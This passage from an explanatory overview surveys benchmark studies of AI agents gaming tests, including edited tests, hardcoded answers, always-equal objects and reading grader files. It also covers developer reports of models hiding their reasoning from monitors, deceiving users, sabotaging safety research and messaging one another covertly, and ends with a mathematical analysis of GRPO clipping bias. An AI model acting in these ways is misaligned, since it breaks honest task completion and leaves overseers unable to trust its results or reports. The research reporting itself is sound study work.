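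GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some of the methods were elaborate. A program can satisfy two contradictory tests by counting its calls and changing its result, or by returning an object that compares as equal to anything.

These rates exclude failed attempts to cheat, and they don't show what a model does when an honest solution exists. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, also object that many of the passes came from correcting a wrong test, which a user might want even though the instructions forbade it. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests (more than 79% of the time). The objection applies less well to GPT-5 and o3, because they also often used the elaborate methods, which are much harder to excuse.

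The prompt can affect the cheating rate more than the choice of model does. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time with one that told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the model hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

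### Tasks with an honest solution

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and left most of the tests in a folder where the agent could read and edit them. They held back the rest, watched for edits to the test files, had language models judge the code, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand. On the 145 problems with sound tests, they found one case of hardcoded answers or edited tests with GPT-5, three with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the other nine, whose tests contain an error or reject some right answers, they found four, three and two.

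With only nine problems, a result of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 79%. The result also depends on what counts as gaming. On 20.7% of the sound problems, Claude Sonnet 4 submitted what the team calls a heuristic solution, such as a program that solves small inputs and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Three of these solutions passed even the hidden tests. Counting all the heuristic solutions as gaming would raise the model's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%.

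In a May 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues included newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no clear trend in gaming rates over time, though rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They can't rule out that the gaming has moved to harder tasks, because the problems stayed the same while the models improved.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, none newer than Claude Opus 4.5, on longer jobs such as preparing data and training a classifier on it, or tracing a fault through server logs. A grader outside the model's workspace recomputes the correct output, and a set of rules searches the record of commands for exploits, so a run can be both correct and exploitative. In one run, o3 had to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log. It found a grader's file that already listed them and copied the list. The rules count this as an exploit,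 although the prompt did not forbid the use of any file.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the tasks harder to solve honestly, by adding data and tightening limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The rates rose for all 13 models, to between 1.2% and 22.3%. The increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 13.

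Thaman closed the shortcuts by restricting file access, protecting the grading files and verifying each step, which cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. (The 13 standard rates average only 4.6%, so this comparison presumably covers a different mix of tasks.) The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could mostly do the work without the exploits. These changes removed known shortcuts, but a model might still exploit a new one.

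### The models of late 2026

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent agents in September 2026. Each task implies that the agent should work independently and contains a clue to a hidden answer. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata names a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. The overall cheating rate is the average across ten categories, from chess to protein design. In mathematics, the agent has to prove an open conjecture and cheats if it opens a planted proof. In software engineering, it cheats if it looks for the existing fix.

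| Agent | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% |

These figures count both successful and failed attempts. Some of the categories have little to do with an automatic check, such as one that measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion. *CheatBench* therefore measures how readily an agent breaks unstated expectations, which is broader than check-gaming. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

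The harness, the software through which a model uses its tools, can greatly change how often the model cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's harness and 96.6% with a general one. GPT-6 Astra's average barely changed (51.7% and 49.2%) because large changes in different categories cancelled out. Its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games. Both comparisons exclude the category on users' opinions.

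Most of these tests included GPT-5, and its results show that a single rate means little. The table includes a 2025 evaluation that Gabor and colleagues cite from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

| Test of GPT-5 | What counts as gaming | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, one-off SWE-bench | Any pass | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues, one-off LiveCodeBench | Any pass | 2.9% |
| Gabor and colleagues, sound tests | Hardcoding answers or editing tests | 0.7% |
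| Gabor and colleagues, faulty tests | Hardcoding answers or editing tests | 44% |
| METR's software and research tasks, 2025 | Runs that METR identified as reward hacking | 2.3% |
| Phan and colleagues, factorising a number in an interview | Reading a planted answer or using forbidden code | 100% |
| Phan and colleagues, software engineering | Looking for the existing fix | 0% |

Telling models not to cheat does not reliably prevent gaming. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven agents gamed 57.1% of runs, and prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* almost eliminated gaming, perhaps partly because it gave models the option to stop and report the problem.

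A later comparison by the security company Gray Swan found much lower rates for some developers' models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the evaluation 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *CheatBench* reports different rates for Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Opus 5.5 again did far better than the other two.

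### How far gaming can move a headline figure

METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). The figure depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheats.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 20 hours. It solves the task honestly twice, cheats five times and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if METR counts cheating as failure, 70% if METR counts it as success, and 40% if METR drops the cheating runs. A 20% rate would suggest a horizon below 20 hours, and a 70% rate would suggest one above 20 hours.

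METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same harness. For example, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
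| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so scoring it as either a failure or a success is a guess. Dropping such runs avoids the guess, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR judged from other benchmarks that Sol was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

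Gaming can also inflate ordinary benchmark scores. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit by the coding-software company Cursor. Cursor used a model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the model classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent had retrieved a known fix instead of working it out. If that is right, only the other 37% of successes are evidence of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

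### What developers have seen during training

Tests of finished models can't show where the behaviour came from, but developers can examine their own training runs. In March 2025, OpenAI published reasoning that its models had written during training, including plans to make a verification function always return true. Rogero reports that when developers include a monitor of this reasoning in the reward, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

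In a November 2025 study, Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate the reward and then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and then deceived users and sabotaged safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the deception and sabotage. Because of the hints, the study is better evidence that training strengthens a known exploit than that a model would find one unaided. The same is true of the small-model experiments in which a few bad examples were enough.

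Developers have reported more cases since. Phan and colleagues say that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned, and to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Rogero says that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months, at first to pass messages to one another, before a crash exposed them in July 2026. Rogero thinks training reinforced this behaviour, which would be true only if the exploits helped the models earn reward.

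The most direct evidence on a large model comes from a 2026 study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes. The researchers fine-tuned versions of o3 on statements about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward. When a human's instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward, the model favoured the grader, and this tendency grew stronger as training progressed. Because the study followed one model through training, it avoids most of the differences that confuse comparisons between products.

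Recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a model, contain mixed evidence. The GPT-5.6 card, as quoted by R&D World, describes "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That category includes more than gaming, so gaming may not have fallen by the same proportion.

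### Can test results show that training is the cause?

Thaman's main evidence is a comparison of two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly by imitating examples after pretraining, had an exploit rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly on the base model, had a rate of 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four task families and is far too large to be due to chance.

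But the models differ in more than reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was also trained without the stage in which a model imitates good answers, so it may have learned less about staying within a task. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. He finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where the models that rely most on reinforcement learning for reasoning have the higher rates, but those comparisons are weaker because the models also differ in ability and training data. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't make gaming inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rates and Thaman counts it as part of their training too.

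A model's ability to cheat is difficult to separate from its inclination to do so. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. They also followed up fewer of the clues they did find, so ability doesn't fully explain the difference. On the creative-writing tasks, however, GPT-5 cheated more often than the newer GPT-6 Astra (95% compared with 35%).

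In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear relation between ability and cheating. AISI thinks the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, substantially affect how much a model cheats. This is plausible, but it means that a finished model's cheating rate reflects both the training that encouraged gaming and the training that suppressed it, which a test can't separate.

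A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its results for GPT-6 Astra. In *CheatBench*, agents that voiced suspicion of a test did not cheat less, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. Sol may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed just as often but mentioned it less. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

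## What does clipping do when the reward carries no information?

If a checker passes or fails each response by flipping a fair coin, the reward carries no information, and no change to the policy can raise its expected reward. A model trained this way may still change. If it changes in the same direction in run after run, the training algorithm must be the cause, but if the direction varies between runs, the cause is probably chance. Random rewards therefore expose an effect of the clipping rule that is hard to see when an informative reward is also changing the policy.

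### Why the average update should be zero

Since GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group and coin flips give every rollout the same chance of passing, each rollout's advantage is zero on average. Without clipping, the update from a response is its advantage times the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. The advantage doesn't depend on the response, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

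$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)\big]=0$$

Here π(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to rollout *y*ᵢ, and ∇ is the gradient. The result holds for any pass probability. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) use it in *Spurious Rewards* to argue that random rewards would not help merely because most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, since most of the penalised answers would then be right too.

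An uninformative reward still produces nonzero updates. If three of eight rollouts happen to pass, they each get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77, so training makes three arbitrary responses more likely. Over many batches, these updates amount to a random walk that can take the policy far from its starting point.

The argument also covers only the expected direction of one small step. Random disturbance might lower a good model's accuracy on average, even if no single step favours worse responses. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that even without clipping, random rewards shift the policy's entropy (how spread out its choices are) by an amount that grows with the square of the learning rate. To measure the effect of clipping, researchers should therefore compare a clipped run with an unclipped run that also uses random rewards,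 not only with the untrained model.

### Which gradients the rule removes

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) splits GRPO's clipped objective by the sign of the advantage *A*. For a single token with probability ratio *w* and clipping range ε, it becomes

$$L=\begin{cases}A\cdot\min(w,\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A>0\\[2pt] A\cdot\max(w,\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A<0\end{cases}$$

Once the minimum or maximum selects the fixed limit, changing the policy no longer changes the objective, so the token's gradient is zero. With ε at 0.2, the effect on the token's probability is as follows:

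| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises it | Raises it | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Lowers it | Lowers it |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only if the gradient would push the ratio further outside the band. A token with a ratio of 1.3 and a negative advantage keeps its gradient, which brings the ratio back down. This can happen when earlier updates on other responses from the same batch have already raised the token's probability.

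Under a random reward, positive and negative advantages balance. Shao and colleagues average over them to find the push that remains. Let μ be the average of the advantage's positive part, counting negative advantages as zero. The negative part has the same average size, because the advantage as a whole averages zero. For groups of eight and a fair coin, μ is about 0.46. The average gradient for a token is then

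$$\nabla_\theta w\cdot\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if } w<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le w\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu & \text{if } w>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

When a token's probability ratio is inside the clipping range, the updates that raise its probability and those that lower it cancel on average. Above the range, clipping removes the updates that raise the probability and leaves those that lower it, and below the range it does the opposite. The average update should be zero everywhere, so the nonzero average outside the range is the bias that clipping introduces.

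The derivation leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference model. It also assumes that a token's advantage is independent of its current ratio. This is roughly true if training uses each rollout for only one update, because the rollout's reward has not yet affected the policy. The assumption fails if training reuses the same rollouts several times, because the tokens whose probabilities have risen will then mostly be those with positive advantages. The formula also treats each token separately, although raising one token's probability must lower the others'.

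Clipping also has an effect only when each batch of rollouts is used for more than one update. The first update starts from the same policy that sampled the rollouts, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping removes nothing. Shao and colleagues used batches of 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and 128 rollouts per update. Each batch therefore supplied eight updates, and clipping could affect all but the first.

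### Why likely tokens gain

As described so far, the bias pulls ratios back towards the band. It also favours likely tokens, because both limits are multiples of the token's original probability. A language model gives every possible token a score, and adding *x* to one token's score multiplies its odds (its probability divided by that of all the other tokens together) by *e*ˣ. The table shows the limits for three starting probabilities and the change in score needed to reach each limit.

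| Probability at sampling | Upper limit | Lower limit | Score change to reach upper limit | Score change to reach lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.68 | Impossible | −0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 | +0.19 | −0.23 |

No probability can exceed 1, so a token that starts above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 can never reach the upper limit. Shao and colleagues conclude that the average push on such a token is never downward, while a token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same derivation in *Reasoning or Memorization* and add the case of a token at 0.5. They argue that this token gets almost no push either way, because random updates seldom move it outside 0.4 to 0.6. They call the overall preference for likely tokens an exploitation bias.

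This argument is right about the direction but incomplete. Clipping never pushes the 0.85 token down, but it pushes the token up only after the token has lost a fifth of its probability. Reaching that limit takes a larger change in score than reaching any other reachable limit in the table, so direct pushes on likely tokens must be rare. Unlikely tokens cross their limits much more easily, and pushing them down raises the likely token because the probabilities sum to 1.

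Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and earlier updates from the same batch have raised or lowered the second token's score by 0.23, with equal chance. If the score rose, the token's probability is now 0.182 and its ratio is 1.21, which is above the clipping limit, so the next update lowers the probability on average. If the score fell, the probability is 0.123 and the ratio is 0.82, which is within the limits, so the next update doesn't change the probability on average. Across the two cases, clipping therefore shifts probability from the second token to the first, even though the reward doesn't depend on which token is chosen.

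Larger changes reach both limits, but the upward and downward pushes remain unequal. If the score changed by 0.5 in either direction, the second token's probability is either 0.225 or 0.097. The average push on its score has size μ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its current probability. The push is 0.175μ downward in the first case and 0.087μ upward in the second, so the downward push is about twice as strong.

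In June 2025, Shao and colleagues presented clipping bias as a conjecture, and their abstract left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they use the bias to explain their results. Their direct evidence for the mechanism comes from random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the average probability the model gave to the tokens it generated rose during training with clipping but stayed roughly constant without it.

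### Four algorithms under the same random reward

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms. An algorithm that follows the true gradient should leave average performance across runs unchanged, so any other result points to a defect. They compared two algorithms designed to follow that gradient with two that use clipping.

RLOO is a version of REINFORCE, which makes each response's update proportional to its reward minus a baseline. RLOO's baseline is the average reward of the other responses in the group. If two of eight responses pass, a passing response gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a failing one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. These values are about half of GRPO's +1.73 and −0.58, in the same ratio.

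REBEL compares pairs of responses to the same prompt. For responses *y* and *y′* with rewards *r* and *r′*, it chooses the policy that minimises the average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\right]-(r-r')\right)^2$$

where η controls the step size. The policy should raise the probability of *y* relative to *y′* in proportion to the difference between their rewards. With random rewards this difference averages zero for every pair, so the best fit on average is to change nothing.

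Oertell and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO. RLOO and REBEL changed performance only when the rewards were true. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably under random rewards, in either direction. GRPO, for instance, improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

Oertell and colleagues blame heuristics such as clipping and normalisation. Clipping is the better candidate, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can't create a consistent drift. It changes the size of GRPO's advantages, but they still average zero when rewards are coin flips.

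The opposite results with different seeds are harder to interpret, because a steady push from the same starting model should usually change accuracy in the same direction. The difference may be mostly due to chance, which would make GRPO more unstable than biased here. Clipping might also amplify random changes. Its limits are reset with every new batch, so the bias favours whatever is likely at that moment, including behaviours that became likely through earlier random updates. Two seeds are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

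In a second experiment, Oertell and colleagues used a two-armed bandit, a problem in which the policy only chooses between two options, and gave both the same average reward. Training with REINFORCE favoured neither option, but GRPO shifted the policy towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start, as in the two-token example above. The bandit involves no language or mathematics, so neither the model's knowledge nor its memory of a benchmark can explain the shift.

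### Why the two limits have opposite effects on entropy

A policy loses entropy when it shifts towards its most likely tokens. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the upper clipping limit causes this loss, while the lower limit increases entropy.

They start from a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, and calculate how one small update changes the entropy *H*. They do this for the ordinary policy gradient and for the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities. For the natural gradient under a random reward, the result is approximately

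$$\Delta H\approx \eta\,d\,\mu\,\big[P_{\text{low}}(S_{\text{low}}-H)-P_{\text{high}}(S_{\text{high}}-H)\big]$$

Here η is the learning rate, *d* is how often the policy reaches the context, and μ is the same quantity as before. *P*_low is the chance that a token drawn from the current policy has a ratio below the lower limit, and *P*_high is the chance that its ratio is above the upper limit. *S* is the average surprise of those tokens, where surprise is minus the log of a token's probability. Entropy is the average surprise over all tokens. If the tokens outside the limits are more surprising than average, the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it.

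In the two-token example with a score change of 0.5, the bracket is −0.216 when the unlikely token's probability has risen and +0.195 when it has fallen. The upper limit has the larger effect, so entropy falls on average.

This appears to conflict with the account of Shao and colleagues, in which the lower limit helps likely tokens and should therefore reduce entropy, but the two accounts describe different tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.85 to below 0.68, the lower limit pushes it back up, which concentrates the policy. But unlikely tokens reach the lower limit much more easily, and pushing them back up spreads the policy out. The upper limit applies only to tokens that start below 0.83, so it mainly holds unlikely tokens down. The bias towards likely tokens is therefore the net result of partly offsetting effects.

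Park and colleagues prove the signs only for contexts in which one token is dominant. With both limits at 0.2 and a small learning rate, their strictest condition depends on vocabulary size, and for 150,000 tokens it requires the top token to have a probability of about 0.987. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 in 63% of contexts before training and in 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most contexts but not all. The exceptions include many of the contexts where probability is spread across several tokens, which probably have the most effect on the rest of the output.

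Park and colleagues also tested a case where the bias should disappear. When they reset all of a model's weights, so that it gave nearly equal probability to every token, random rewards with clipping left its entropy roughly constant.

The results on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct matched the theory. Under random rewards, tightening the lower clipping limit raised entropy and tightening the upper limit lowered it, averaged over three seeds. Entropy fell with both limits at 0.2, but rose when the upper limit was removed and the lower one stayed at 0.2. Entropy also fell under random rewards in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, which suggests that the bias is general even if its effect on accuracy is not.

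Real training uses shared parameters and the AdamW optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients, so the simplified theory might not apply. To check, Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B one ordinary update, then made four copies of the full training state, including the optimiser's. They gave each copy the same second update with a different combination of limits and measured entropy on the same text. The test used true rewards, so it checks the direction of each limit's effect but not the random-reward case.

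| Calculation or test | Effect of lower limit | Effect of upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, policy gradient | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Theory, natural policy gradient | +0.62 | −1.06 |
| AdamW, other limit off | +0.54 | −1.57 |
| AdamW, other limit on | +0.64 | −1.48 |

All values are in thousandths. The theoretical rows don't include the learning rate, so only their signs and the ratio between the two columns are comparable with the AdamW rows. In every row the upper limit has the larger effect, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9. Turning on both limits lowered entropy by only about 0.0009 in a single update, but a training run has hundreds or thousands of updates.

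Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. They dispute that clipping explains any improvement in accuracy, but their results support the claim that it concentrates the policy.

### Testing for clipping bias

A developer can start by measuring the clip fraction, the share of tokens whose gradient the clipping rule removes, though a single figure for the whole run is not very informative. Chen and colleagues report that the fraction is usually below 1% in GRPO training and never exceeded 0.2% in their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At their average of about 0.1%, clipping affects about four tokens in a 4,096-token response.

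Clipping bias can add up over many updates even if it is small in each one. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with their settings, the raw update is at least 17 times as large as the part the upper limit removes. But under random rewards the raw updates point in random directions and partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a bias in a constant direction grows in proportion to that number. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the raw update would therefore catch up after 17² = 289 updates. This is only a rough estimate, because a real bias won't keep exactly the same direction.

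Splitting the clip fraction by token probability makes it more informative. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens* (2025) divides tokens into four groups by probability and finds that the least likely ones produce disproportionately large gradients in GRPO. Logging the clip fraction for each group, separately for the two limits, shows whether clipping falls mainly on unlikely tokens and which limit acts more often. The log should count only tokens whose gradient the rule removes, because a ratio can be outside the band while the gradient remains. The log can also reveal software errors, since with ε at 0.2, no token that started with a probability above 0.83 should reach the upper limit.

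These counts show where clipping acts, but not what it does to the policy. For that, the developer needs a control run without clipping. Shao and colleagues used three methods:

- They deleted the clipping term from the objective.
- They enlarged each update to use the whole batch, which leaves one update per batch.
- They shrank the batch to the size of one update, which has the same effect.

In their random-reward runs, none of the three reproduced the clipped run's behaviour within 650 steps. Unclipped runs with different seeds rose or fell by chance.

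Deleting the clipping term is the simplest method, but it also removes a safeguard against instability. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and found that plain REINFORCE collapsed, while variants with clipping did not. One of Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, on a distilled Llama model, improved for 100 steps before its gradients exploded at around step 150. If an unclipped control does badly, instability may be the reason, in which case the comparison provides little evidence about bias.

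Using one update per batch avoids this problem, because each update then follows the policy that generated its data. Shrinking the batch is a better way to do this than enlarging the update, which also averages out more of the noise and reduces the number of updates. Shrinking the batch keeps the size and number of updates the same but requires more frequent sampling. Removing one limit at a time, as Park and colleagues did, can then show which limit is responsible.

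The random-reward run needs several seeds. Suppose five runs change accuracy by +12, −8, +3, −10 and +5 points. The average is +0.4 with a standard error of about 4, so there is no sign of a consistent effect, but a researcher who did only the first run would report a 12-point gain. If entropy fell in all five runs, that would be better evidence of a bias, since this would happen by chance once in 32 times if rises and falls were equally likely. Entropy is also a better measure because the theory predicts its direction, while accuracy rises only if the model's likely responses are also correct.

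The pass probability matters less than the seeds, as long as most groups contain both passes and failures. With a fair coin and 16 rollouts, nearly every group does. With a pass probability of 0.001, the lowest non-zero value that Shao and colleagues tried, about 98% of groups contain no pass and provide no update. A pass probability of zero is a useful extra control because it makes every advantage zero. If the policy still changes, the cause is something other than the reward or clipping, such as a penalty term or a software error.

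The test should use the same learning rate, clipping limits and number of updates per batch as the run it checks. These settings determine how far the ratios move before the next batch is sampled, so an algorithm that does not drift with one update per batch may drift with eight.

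## Why did some models improve when rewarded at random?

Clipping makes a model favour responses it already tends to give, even when rewards are random. Whether this raises the score depends on how good those responses are. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. They think clipping strengthened a useful habit. Other researchers argue that the model had memorised the benchmark, or that a strong enough model can improve under almost any reward. Much of the gain also seems to come from a prompt that made the untrained model look worse than it was.

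### Five rewards for one model

The team trained the model with GRPO on DeepScaleR's competition problems and changed only the rule for which responses earned a 1. Under the random rule, the reward did not depend on the response. Under the format rule, a response earned a 1 if it contained a non-empty box. For the majority-vote rule, the team sampled 64 answers to each problem from the untrained model and rewarded the most common one, right or wrong. For the incorrect-label rule, they kept only the problems where the most common answer was wrong and rewarded that answer.

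Interconnects published early figures in May 2025, and the paper by Shao and colleagues followed in June with different ones. The paper's February 2026 revision kept the June figures for random and true rewards, so those are current.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, May 2025 post | Gain on MATH-500, paper |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 24.6 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 21.2 | 24.1 |
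| Random | 15.8 | 21.4 |
| Format | 19.8 | 13.8 |

The format reward beat the random one by 4 points in May and trailed it by almost 8 in June, so their ranking is not reliable. The length of training may explain part of the change, since the random run in the paper had gained 15.6 points after 150 steps and 21.4 after 300. Random rewards with pass probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 also each added 15 to 20 points, after a period in which accuracy drifted without improving.

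Most other models did not benefit. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models stayed level or got worse under random rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with true rewards. For the two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Shao and colleagues report clear gains only from non-random rewards. The smaller mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did improve under random rewards, but only after about 100 steps.

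### A habit of writing programs

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. For example, when asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, then wrote "output: 10.816653826391969" itself and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Training with each of the spurious rewards raised its frequency above 90%, and the random reward raised it to 95.6%.

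Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. (The paper also gives 29% and 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) If random rewards had raised the share of responses with code to 95.6% and changed nothing else, the score would have risen by about 10 points to about 59.5%, which is roughly half the actual gain.

A breakdown of the random run after 150 steps gives a more detailed picture. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

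| Working before and after training | Problems | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code, then words only | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Words only, then code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Words only, then words only | 33 | 15 | 31 |

The model got 78 more problems right in total, and it had switched from words to code on 64 of those. This seems to strongly support the habit explanation, although responses with code were about as accurate as before, with 62% right after training and 61% before. Accuracy changed more in responses without code, which went from 28% right to 80% right while becoming about half as common. The model may have kept words for easier problems, but it had also largely stopped giving wrong answers in words.

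Some of those bad answers probably failed because the model got stuck repeating itself. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen mathematics models repeat themselves more than Llama or OLMo models, and that responses with code often avoid the problem. A reward that only penalised repeating any string more than ten times also improved both Qwen mathematics models on MATH-500. Code might therefore help partly because a model writing a program is less likely to repeat itself.

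The team also tested whether writing code causes the gains. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, which writes code often but badly, from 41.6% to 22.2%. Rewarding responses for containing the word "python" made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more than 99% of the time within 20 steps and improved its score at least as much as the prompt did.

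Discouraging code reasoning gave mixed results. When the format reward also required that a response not contain "python", it no longer improved the model. But the incorrect-label reward with the same restriction still gave its full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller gain on harder benchmarks. So code reasoning matters, but it isn't the only behaviour that training can strengthen. This test can't be run cleanly with random rewards, because adding the restriction makes the reward favour responses without code, so it is no longer random.

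The habit of writing code helps explain why other models failed to improve. Most of the Llama models and the base OLMo model wrote no code that training could reinforce. A version of OLMo that had been trained on example answers wrote code in 98% of its responses, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% of the time without it. That version did not improve either, as we would expect if clipping strengthens whatever a model does most.

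### What a better prompt does without training

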